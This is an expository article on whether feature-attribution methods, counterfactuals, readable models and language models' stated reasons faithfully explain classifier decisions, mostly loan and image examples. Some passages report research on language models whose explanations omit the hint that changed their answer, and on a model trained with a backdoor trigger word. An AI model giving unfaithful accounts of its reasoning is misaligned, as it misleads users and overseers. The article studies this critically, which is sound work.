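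*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes such a test depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. When a picture has only one object, a map can outline the right thing whether or not the network has learned anything, which makes the original test harder to interpret.

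### Shortcuts nobody has mentioned

Before seeing any explanation, some students in LIME's best-known experiment suspected that the wolf classifier relied on snow. A developer who inherits a faulty model may have nothing to prompt that suspicion.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately gave networks a shortcut to learn by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. They then examined four gradient methods.

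When the researchers knew which shortcut to look for and used images that contained it, the attributions revealed the tags and stripes but were less effective for the blur. On images without the shortcut, none of the methods conclusively separated the faulty networks from clean ones. The attributions could also raise false alarms by highlighting a tag that a clean network did not use.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. When the researchers didn't mention possible shortcuts, no explanation helped people detect them. When the researchers did mention them, the only explanation that helped was one that measures how much a network relies on a concept chosen in advance, and it helped only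 with visible shortcuts. The study didn't test LIME or SHAP, but SmoothGrad's failure shows that a map that helps someone who already suspects a shortcut may not help someone who doesn't.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the information is often in the explanations even if people can't see it. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, on simple images of shapes, and then trained another classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their heat maps. On new networks, it was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. But this classifier has to be trained on many networks with the same shortcut it is supposed to find, and a developer who doesn't suspect a shortcut won't have them.

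A heat map also can't highlight something that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to their training images, so it often classified sheep without the patch as cows. Finding that the missing patch caused such a mistake required tracing the prediction back to regions of the training images.

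Bad explanations can do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people learned to predict the output of a classifier trained on a biased set of photographs of wolves and huskies. Those who saw uninformative explanations while learning made worse predictions than those who saw none. A developer can also deliberately design a classifier so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of it.

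### Tables, text and images

Compared with guessing, LIME and SHAP do best on tabular data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared attributions with the measured effects of features, using groups of models that were about equally accurate. The first two rows below show its results. The third comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, and measured how much of the attribution fell on that word.

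| Data | Measure | LIME | SHAP | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in California | rank correlation with effects | 0.71 | 0.63 | about 0 (random numbers) |
| Wine quality | rank correlation with effects | 0.31 | 0.29 | about 0 (random numbers) |
| Text with a trigger word | share on the trigger | 0.37 | 0.14 (Kernel SHAP), 0.67 (sampling) | 1.00 (removing one word at a time) |

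On tabular data, the choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice between LIME and SHAP. But random numbers are an easy baseline to beat, and Pereira and colleagues' selectivity results suggest that feature ablation would often have ranked the features about as well as LIME or SHAP.

On the trigger test, removing one word at a time beat both methods. The task suits this approach because one word decides the response. But exact Shapley values would also give a single decisive word all the attribution, so either the estimates behind the scores of 0.14 and 0.67 were poor or other words mattered in the shortened prompts. In a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method put more than 8% of the attribution on the trigger.

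Another simple baseline, a single linear model, did well in an experiment by Arora and others, which Galinkin describes. People edited hotel reviews to make BERT, the language model classifying them, less confident, while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients gave them no advantage, but the weights of the linear model, which was trained to imitate BERT on all the reviews, did help.

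For images, the evidence on LIME and SHAP is thinner. The two methods ranked the patches in Krishna and colleagues' photographs very similarly, but nobody checked those rankings against the network. Lee and colleagues tested only gradient methods on images. When the background carried no information about the label, 94% to 96% of the attribution fell on the relevant shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer, a newer design that can combine distant parts of an image from the start. These were trained networks, so the transformer may really have used the background. LIME's clearest successes on images are finding the snow behind the wolves and the identification codes on scanned documents, but in both cases the researchers knew about the shortcut before they ran LIME.

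## Can an attribution tell what would happen if a feature changed?

People who read an attribution usually want to act on it, but the numbers alone don't show what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant can't conclude from a positive number for income that a higher income would raise the score further, and a developer can't conclude from a zero that the feature doesn't matter.

The loan classifier is a counterexample to the second one. With the all-zero applicant as the reference, the fourth-row applicant's debt has a Shapley value of 0, yet the applicant would be approved if that debt were low.

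The first conclusion fails even for a linear model, where a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If income has a positive weight, someone with a below-average income gets a negative attribution, even though earning more would raise their score. Applying the conclusion only to above-average values fixes this for linear models, but not for models in general.

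A feature value above the average can have a negative attribution even when a small increase in the feature would raise the model's output. This happens with the one-feature model f(x) = x² − x at the instance x = 1, if the reference distribution is −1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.3. The distribution's mean is 0 and its mean square is 0.6, so the model's average output is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Its output at the instance is 0. Because the model has only one feature, that feature's attribution is the whole difference, 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. But the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1, so a small increase in x raises the output.

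The attribution at x = 1 is negative because of the model's value at the other end of the range, where f(−1) = 2. By changing the model only around −1, we can give the attribution at x = 1 any value.

| Output at x = −1 | Average output | Attribution at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the original model) | 0.6 | −0.6 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −2 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +1 |

### A general theorem

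Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this problem affects a whole class of methods. They first posted the result in 2022. It covers any method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X comes from the reference distribution.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

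For such a sum, the two properties together imply that the attribution of feature j is fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem also assumes that the question concerns the model's behaviour near the instance, while the reference distribution includes values further away. Its other assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the instance with very different behaviour elsewhere, which is easily true of neural networks.

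Now suppose someone uses the attribution to answer a yes/no question, such as whether raising a feature would raise the score. Their sensitivity is the probability that they answer "yes" when "yes" is right, and their specificity is the probability that they answer "no" when "no" is right. Both are worst cases, meaning the lowest value for any model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, whatever rule the person follows,

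specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof constructs two models that a reader of attributions can't tell apart:

1. Take one model for which the right answer is "yes" and another for which it is "no".
2. Change both models away from the instance until they have the same attributions. Their behaviour near the instance stays the same, and so do the right answers.
3. The person sees identical attributions, so they say "yes" with the same probability p in both cases. Their sensitivity is therefore at most p and their specificity at most 1 − p.

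For example, a second model might equal 1 − x near the instance, x = 1, and return 2 at x = −1 and 0 at x = 0. Its attribution at x = 1 is −0.6, the same as for x² − x, but its slope there is −1 instead of +1. With more features, we can make the same change to each feature's own function.

### What "random guessing" means here

Someone who ignores the explanation and says "yes" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. These add up to 1, the maximum under the theorem. By this measure, complete and linear methods can fail to improve on random guessing.

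The theorem shows that no rule for reading attributions beats guessing on every model in the class, but it doesn't show that a given rule fails on the model a bank has actually trained. It also covers only rules that use a single explanation. In the one-feature example, subtracting the attribution at x = 1 from the attribution at x = 1.1 cancels the average and leaves exactly f(1.1) − f(1). However, anyone who can request a second explanation could usually query the model at 1.1 instead.

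Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim. SHAP meets the two requirements in the theorem, but meeting them doesn't help with questions about local changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, across a simple family of randomly chosen models with a reference mean of 0, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Quadratic models give a similar figure. Suppose f(x) = ax² + bx, with a and b drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and the instance and reference are the same as in the earlier example. The attribution is 0.4a + b and the slope is 2a + b, and they have opposite signs for 27.5% of these models. The attribution is therefore better than guessing, but it is wrong too often to use for advising an applicant.

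### Why the gradient escapes

The gradient isn't complete. It depends only on the model's behaviour right at the instance, so changing the model elsewhere doesn't affect it. If the gradient for a feature is positive, a small enough increase in that feature must raise the output.

The gradient reliably shows whether the output will rise or fall only when the increase in the feature is small enough, and how small depends on how sharply the model curves. For example, the slope of x² − x at x = 0 is −1, so the output falls at first, but at x = 2 it is 2, up from 0. For an applicant considering an increase of that size, the gradient has the wrong sign.

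Smoothness also limits how badly the complete methods can perform. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, if a model is smooth enough, any attribution satisfying completeness, linearity and one further common requirement equals the gradient times the input plus a remainder. For a linear model the remainder is zero. In the example with x² − x at x = 1, the gradient times the input is 1 and the attribution is −0.6, so the remainder is −1.6, which is larger in magnitude than the gradient times the input. The theorem therefore matters most for models that curve a lot between the instance and the reference.

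### Tests on trained networks

To see whether the same problem arises with ordinary models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested the explanations on recourse, which means finding a change that would improve a person's result, and on identifying spurious features, which a model shouldn't be relying on.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the instance did better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the images.

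These experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* matter because nobody designed the networks to defeat an explanation method. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, so the result for images must have another cause. A possible cause is that the gradient of an image network changes so quickly, as Smilkov and colleagues observed, that it poorly predicts the effect of changing the input by any useful amount.

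In the GPT-2 experiment by Xie and Al-Moubayed, SHAP values for single sentences predicted the size of a feature's effect no better than averaged values when the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence. They had seemed better when inactive features were included, mostly because they distinguished active features from inactive ones.

Some practitioners don't think results like these should stop people from using attributions. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on a method until researchers have perfectly defined what it measures. It accepts the criticisms mainly as guidance for research. This is a reasonable defence of using SHAP to get a first impression of a model, but a much weaker one when someone has a specific question they could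 answer by querying the model.

*VARSHAP* (2025) traces the problem to SHAP's dependence on the model's behaviour far from the instance, and proposes a local attribution based on variance. This addresses the weakness used in the proof. But variance measures how much an output varies, not whether it goes up or down, which an applicant needs to know.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. If we want to know whether raising a feature usually raises the score, we can draw random increases from the range we care about, run the model on each, and count how often the score rises. This method needs no reference distribution and no rule for dividing credit.

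The number of queries needed depends on the precision required. By a standard statistical inequality, 738 random queries to any model are enough to estimate, to within 0.05 and with 95% confidence, the share of changes that raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues' guarantee requires about 20,000 queries for ten features. That is about 20 times as many per feature as Fumagalli and colleagues used to estimate Shapley values, but it is practical for a lender's model that takes a fraction of a millisecond per query. For a large language model, it could require a lot of computation.

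Direct querying has limits too. Random queries can miss a rare exception, and testing one feature at a time doesn't show what happens when two change together. The user must also decide in advance which changes to consider.

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, applied this approach to loan refusals. Lenders in the United States commonly choose the reasons in their notices with SHAP or LIME, and Cheon and colleagues wanted to know whether those reasons help people to get approved. They define the responsiveness of feature j as

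μⱼ(x) = the share of reachable values of feature j for which the model approves

A value is reachable if the person could get there by changing that feature, along with anything that must change with it. Age can't be lowered, and a longer account history requires the person to get older. In one example from the paper, an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the application with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. For our fourth-row applicant, debt scores 1 and late payments score 0.

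The main experiments used three public lending datasets and reduced features to a limited number of values so that every reachable value could be checked. Each notice listed up to four features. The table shows the logistic regression results as percentages of refused applicants.

| Dataset | Could succeed by changing one feature | SHAP named such a feature | LIME named such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
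| HELOC (home equity loans) | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* reports that 77.3% of the SHAP notices and 92.7% of the LIME notices for HELOC named no feature that would help. These figures make the methods look a little worse than they are, because 59% of the refused applicants had no single change that would help. Among the rest, SHAP named a helpful feature for 55% and LIME for 18%. Leaving out features that people can't change raised the share of all SHAP notices that named a helpful feature only from 22.7% to 29.7%.

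The responsiveness method is guaranteed never to pick an unhelpful feature, because it selects features by the same measure that the test uses. An unhelpful reason may still be accurate. A short credit history can be why the model refused someone, and US law requires the lender to say so even if the applicant can do nothing about it. Cheon and colleagues' results show that such a notice is often useless as advice, but they don't show that it misdescribes the decision.

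For 22.2% of the refused HELOC applicants, no possible change to their features would have led to approval. Cheon and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses only savings and whether a person is over 60. If most people over 60 in the training data defaulted, whatever their savings, the most accurate model refuses everyone over 60. A SHAP explanation for such a person still lists features, which suggests that changing them would help. Cheon and colleagues would withhold the list of features in these cases and alert developers or regulators.

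Even a responsive feature can be hard to act on without more detail. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. A boosted-tree model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have got the loan only by earning at least 581 less. A notice that listed only "credit use" or "income" would have misled both applicants.

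### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the change itself: "with low debt, we would have approved your loan." In the standard form, which goes back to Wachter and others in 2017, it is the smallest change v that alters the label:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to label(x + v) ≠ label(x)

An applicant with a low income and high debt has to change both. A counterfactual can show this joint requirement, but an attribution that gives one number per feature can't.

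*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the nearest input with a different label, so every closer input has the original label. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different label. Practical software usually searches locally and returns a weak one, so the person learns a change that would alter the label, but perhaps not the smallest one.

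Several changes may tie as the smallest that would reverse a decision, and a slight difference in the input can alter which one is smallest. Suppose a model refuses applicants when a certain feature is between 4 and 6, and approves everyone else. The smallest change that wins approval is a decrease for an applicant at 4.9 but an increase for one at 5.1, so two almost identical people get opposite advice. An attribution that changed smoothly between them would have to pass through zero, where it would indicate neither direction even though both would work.

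*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves impossibility theorems for counterfactual methods too, showing that no method can satisfy certain combinations of requirements at once. It divides counterfactual explanations into necessary and sufficient reasons, and classes nearly all existing methods as producing local, "credulous" sufficient reasons. Logicians generally use "credulous" for conclusions that hold in at least one possible case, and "sceptical" for those that hold in all. The difference matters to the applicant with the high credit use, because some reductions worked and others didn't.

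Practical methods also have to balance several aims. A change should be small, involve few features, and be something a person can do. *RecourseBench* (2026), which compares methods on income and credit data among others, concludes that these aims conflict and that no single measure is enough. Some methods had no result for certain models because the method and model were incompatible or the method failed to find a valid counterfactual.

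### How much one explanation reveals about a model

Günther and colleagues also asked how much any of these explanations reveals about the model as a whole. Suppose we know only that a model belongs to some class, such as decision trees. Its prediction for one instance narrows the class to the models that give the same prediction, and an explanation narrows it further to those that would also get the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if

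R(models matching the prediction and the explanation) < R(models matching the prediction)

where R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the models in a set can fit random labels.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | linear functions with bounded weights |
| Counterfactual | all differentiable functions | functions with a limited rate of change |
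| SHAP, anchors | decision trees of any depth | shallow decision trees |

Their proof for gradients reverses the construction of Bilodeau and colleagues. It changes the model in a tiny area around the instance to produce any desired gradient, without changing the model's outputs at the other sample points. They illustrate the problem with a function that follows a straight line but has tiny, steep ripples. The gradient at one point then describes a ripple and does not show the direction of the line.

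They conclude that current explanations of single decisions are meaningless unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a surrounding region, and they doubt that such explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the mathematics supports. A counterfactual may leave the set of possible models just as complex as before, but it still shows a refused applicant one application that the lender would approve. The conclusion is sound for an auditor who wants to infer how the lender treats other people. The remedy is also practical, since a lender could state that an explanation holds for all incomes within 5% of the applicant's.

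Attributions can also change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and decisive about every pair of features. If one model relies more on feature A and an equally good one relies more on feature B, a faithful ranking must order A and B differently for each model, so it can't be stable. Leaving A and B tied is the only way to avoid this conflict. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem.

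Counterfactual advice can also stop working. An applicant may spend a year paying off debt, but the lender may have replaced its model by then. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala and Gupta, 2026) analyses how the advice itself can cause this. If a model gives higher scores to people with more credit cards, applicants can open accounts they don't need, which raises their scores without making them more likely to repay. The model becomes less accurate, the lender retrains it, and the advice no longer works. In the paper's mathematical model, recommending only changes that improve a person's real ability to repay reduces the effect of such gaming. But to give that advice, a lender needs to know what causes people to repay, and it can't learn this by querying the classifier.

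## Do readable models, or models that state their reasons, make attribution unnecessary?

All the methods so far explain a model after it has been trained. Rudin objects to this approach for important decisions such as parole or credit. She wants developers to train a classifier that people can read, so that its calculation is the explanation.

Her main argument is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the black box on every input, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box. If a simple model agrees with a black box in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a person reading the explanation can't tell which group their case is in.

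This is a good argument against surrogate models, but it doesn't apply to narrower claims such as sufficient reasons and counterfactuals, which are incomplete but can still be true. The sufficient reason "high debt is enough for a refusal" leaves out the scores, but it is exactly true of the loan classifier. The counterfactual "with low debt, we would have approved the loan" is also exactly true.

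Rudin also gives practical reasons for preferring readable models. COMPAS, the rearrest score, requires more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate, and anyone could check it by hand. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to weigh it separately. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this, but they could see the omission at once in a readable model.

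### Reading an additive model

Short rule lists and trees are easy to read, apart from the redundant conditions in tree paths. Additive models are more flexible. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains, they extend linear models by allowing any curve for a feature instead of a straight line:

g(p) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

For a classifier, g(p) is usually the log-odds of the predicted probability p. Newer versions also have terms for pairs of features. The best-known is the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research. It builds each curve from many small decision trees, taking the features in turn so that each tree uses only one. The height of each curve at the applicant's value is that feature's contribution to the prediction. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), such explanations are exact, because the prediction is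 the sum of these contributions.

If a lender used the formula −0.05 + 0.3I + 0.3D + 0.2L as its classifier, the coefficients would fully explain every decision, because an additive model has no second model behind it that the explanation could get wrong. The same formula was misleading as LIME's explanation of our loan classifier, because it counted a high income in the fourth-row applicant's favor even though that income was irrelevant.

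Pairs of features bring back part of the old problem. The loan classifier is itself an additive model with one pair term, 0.6·I·D, but there is more than one way to write it. A common convention is to shift as much as possible into the single-feature terms and to centre every term so that its average is zero. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, this gives:

| Applicant | Average score | Income | Debt | Late payments | Income and debt jointly | Score |
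|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top row | 0.35 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.1 | +0.15 | 0.9 |
| fourth row | 0.35 | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.1 | −0.15 | 0.1 |

The income curve gives the fourth-row applicant's high income +0.15, although it made no difference. The joint term cancels this, so a reader who looks only at the income curve gets the wrong answer, even though every number is exact. Readers also have more to check as features are added, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of features.

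### How large is the accuracy gap?

Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better. She argues that accuracy and readability do not necessarily conflict, especially for tables whose columns have clear meanings. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This is one researcher's experience, not a systematic comparison.

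Other researchers took positions in between. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) agrees that complex models aren't always more accurate but maintains that the trade-off occurs in some situations. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and adopting a complex one only if the gain is significant and relevant. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that raises a more fundamental objection. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but it also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

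On some data, readable models are almost as accurate as black boxes. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with nine other models on health survey data. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost's boosted trees and 0.8440 for TabICL, a neural network pretrained on many tables. It took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

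Larger benchmarks are less favourable. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. It used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. The explainable boosting machine was rated 1292 after tuning and ensembling. The last column is calculated from the Elo formula.

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Expected wins for the explainable boosting machine |
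|---|---|---|
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 84% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 20% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 17% |

So the readable model would usually lose to the best black boxes. But an Elo rating counts a loss by 0.001 as much as a loss by 0.1. The rating of 1292 is also for a weighted combination of several machines, which is no longer exactly additive if it averages their probabilities instead of their log-odds.

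In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (November 2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues reported a better result for a new additive model with pair terms, which ranked in the top third of more than 30 models on a benchmark of 300 datasets. They then cut a connected region out of the training data in each of 40 regression datasets and tested the model inside that region. Its performance fell significantly less than LightGBM's, probably because smooth curves continue sensibly into a gap. This matters to a lender whose future applicants may not resemble its past ones. However, the model is harder to read, because it starts with terms for every pair of features and several curves of different resolution for each.

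Black boxes have improved. *TabTune* (2025) finds that pretrained networks for tables are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one such network, TabPFN, averaged 0.854 over 49 classification datasets, while XGBoost's boosted trees averaged 0.828. Two percentage points of accuracy would mean 2,000 fewer errors per 100,000 loan applications, which could reasonably matter to a lender.

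Developers who want a readable classifier also have no consistently best method to pick. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers. For classification, the ranking of methods varied between datasets, and a dataset's properties gave little guidance on which to choose.

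For a new classifier on tabular data, a readable model solves the problem of faithfulness, often with a small loss of accuracy. But as the asthma rule showed, being able to read a model's reasons doesn't establish whether they are causes in the world. A readable model also doesn't help an applicant whose lender already uses a black box. Rudin sees a commercial obstacle to adopting readable models, since a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could read the model.

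### A language model with built-in attributions

Text is harder, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it and no single curve can represent it. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues described how they trained Steerling-8B so that its attributions would be faithful by design. They require two things of a faithful attribution:

- Agreement: the attribution predicts how the output will change when someone intervenes, to within a stated tolerance.
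- Validity: the intervention leads only to inputs or internal states that the training prepared the model for.

The blank marker from Steerling-8B's training meets the second condition for removed words. However, Madsen and colleagues score the words of a long prompt with Integrated Gradients, using the marker as the reference. They describe the path from the marker to the word as familiar to the model, but only the two ends of that path occur in training, not the blends between them.

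The second kind of attribution concerns concepts, such as "sports" or "formal tone". Software labelled the training text with more than 33,000 of these. Just before its last layer, the model splits its internal state into three parts: k, a weighted sum of the labelled concepts; u, a weighted sum of further concepts that the model learned without labels; and ε, the remainder. The last layer multiplies this state by a fixed list of weights W for each possible word y, so the word's score splits in the same way:

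score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

Each concept's share is therefore exact. If "sports" contributes 1.5 to a word's score, removing it at this point lowers the score by 1.5. In the final version, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts, plus the remainder, contribute to a prediction.

This exactness covers only the last step. The layers that turn the text into concepts are as hard to read as in any other language model, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. In the version trained to follow instructions, concepts made up 89% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts. Labels can also be incomplete. In an example from the paper, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The attribution would still predict the effect of removing the concept, but the reader would not learn that gender had played a part.

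An early experiment by Madsen and colleagues showed how much the validity condition matters. They added concepts to the model's earlier layers to steer what it wrote. Some less common concepts had no effect at any strength, because the model had not been trained with such additions. After further training that included them, the average rating for how clearly the text expressed the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

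The model's performance is mixed. The table shows average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Base version, 7 tests | Instruction-trained version, 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call the model competitive because the others used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is fair for the base version but generous for the instruction-trained one, which is about 20 points behind the best three. The table can't isolate how much interpretability reduces performance, since the models also differ in their training data. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept layer on the same data. The loss in performance did not grow over a thousandfold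 range of computation, but any estimate for much larger models is an extrapolation.

A developer who builds a text classifier on such a model gets an exact share for each concept and a sensible way to remove words. The method does not explain how the words produced the concepts, and it does not help with a language model that somebody else has trained in the ordinary way.

### A stated reason is another output

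It seems easier to give an ordinary language model the loan application as text, ask it to approve or refuse, and then ask why. The answer will be fluent and specific, and it may be right.

The model produces the label by computing a score for each possible next word from the text of the application. When someone asks for a reason, it runs again on that text plus the label and the question, and writes the reason one word at a time. It may produce whatever a person would be likely to write after such a refusal. Late payments are a common reason for refusing loans, so "because of your late payments" is a likely continuation even if the debt decided the case. As Madsen and colleagues point out, ordinary training doesn't penalise this mismatch, because it doesn't tie the words of an explanation to the calculation behind the answer.

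Asking for the reasoning before the label changes this only partly. The label can then depend on the reasoning, which is now part of the model's input. But the input still includes the application, so the label can also depend directly on the application in ways not stated in the reasoning.

Sheh and Monteath distinguish introspective explanations, which come from the process that made the decision, from rationalisations after the fact. They warn that users may be unable to tell the two apart. A decision path and a language model's stated reason can be worded identically, but only the path necessarily describes how the program reached its decision.

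### Changing the input and checking the reason

A stated reason can at least be tested by changing one thing in the input and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, that thing mattered, and a faithful reason should mention it. For example, if a language model refuses the fourth-row applicant but approves the same application with low debt, a refusal letter that mentions only late payments fails the test.

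Turpin and others (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a prompt whose worked examples all had (A) as the correct answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, as the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. Of 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue suggested, only one mentioned the cue.

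Those models are now obsolete, but Chen and others (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and selected the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Newer models may do better or worse, but the results show that a long and detailed explanation can omit what changed the answer.

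Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a reason that lists every item on the application will always mention the one that changed. Naming all three features gave the best possible comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the same way. The test also covers only the changes that someone thought to make. A refused applicant can therefore read the stated reason but cannot tell from it whether it is faithful to the model. The reason is a hypothesis that someone still has to check by querying the model.

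### Agents that explain another classifier

A language model can also do that checking itself, for a different classifier. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, published in May, built an agent that explains other models with the help of tools, including SHAP, a search for counterfactuals, and a what-if tool that edits the input and runs the model again. The agent, called FAX, works in these steps:

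1. Choose tools, run them, and draft an explanation.
2. Split the draft into separate claims, such as "the model chose this action because it lacked iron".
3. Test doubtful claims with the what-if tool or the counterfactual search, using up to three queries per claim. SHAP may suggest a claim but can't confirm one.
4. Keep the claims that passed, remove or rewrite those that failed, and drop or qualify the undecided ones.

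Their main test used three programs that play the survival game Crafter with different aims, such as collecting diamonds or avoiding fights. A second language model read each explanation and used it to make five predictions about what the program would do in altered situations. The researchers then ran the program to check them. They measured faithfulness as the share of correct predictions, and fluency as a language model's rating of the writing.

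| Explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Agent with tools, no checking | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Agent that rereads and revises its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Tool results without a language model | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Testing the claims in the language model's explanations improved them, while giving the model access to SHAP and the other tools, or asking it to reconsider, hardly helped. Part of the gain may come from the method's similarity to the test used for scoring, since both edit the situation and run the program. The score also doesn't measure what share of an explanation's statements are true, and the study had no human participants.

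The researchers also tried ordinary classifiers for diabetes, rearrest and credit risk. Here the task was to predict whether an edit would raise or lower the classifier's probability, so guessing scores about 0.5. Surprisingly, the language model without tools did best, scoring 0.74 against 0.70 for FAX. It had never queried the classifiers, but it had general knowledge of what predicts diabetes or rearrest, and the classifiers had learned much the same patterns.

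To separate this knowledge from real explanation, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset (blood glucose level, number of prior crimes and loan size) and retrained the classifiers. A language model's general knowledge still links prior crimes to rearrest, but the retrained classifier cannot use them, so an explanation that cites them would be plausible but false.

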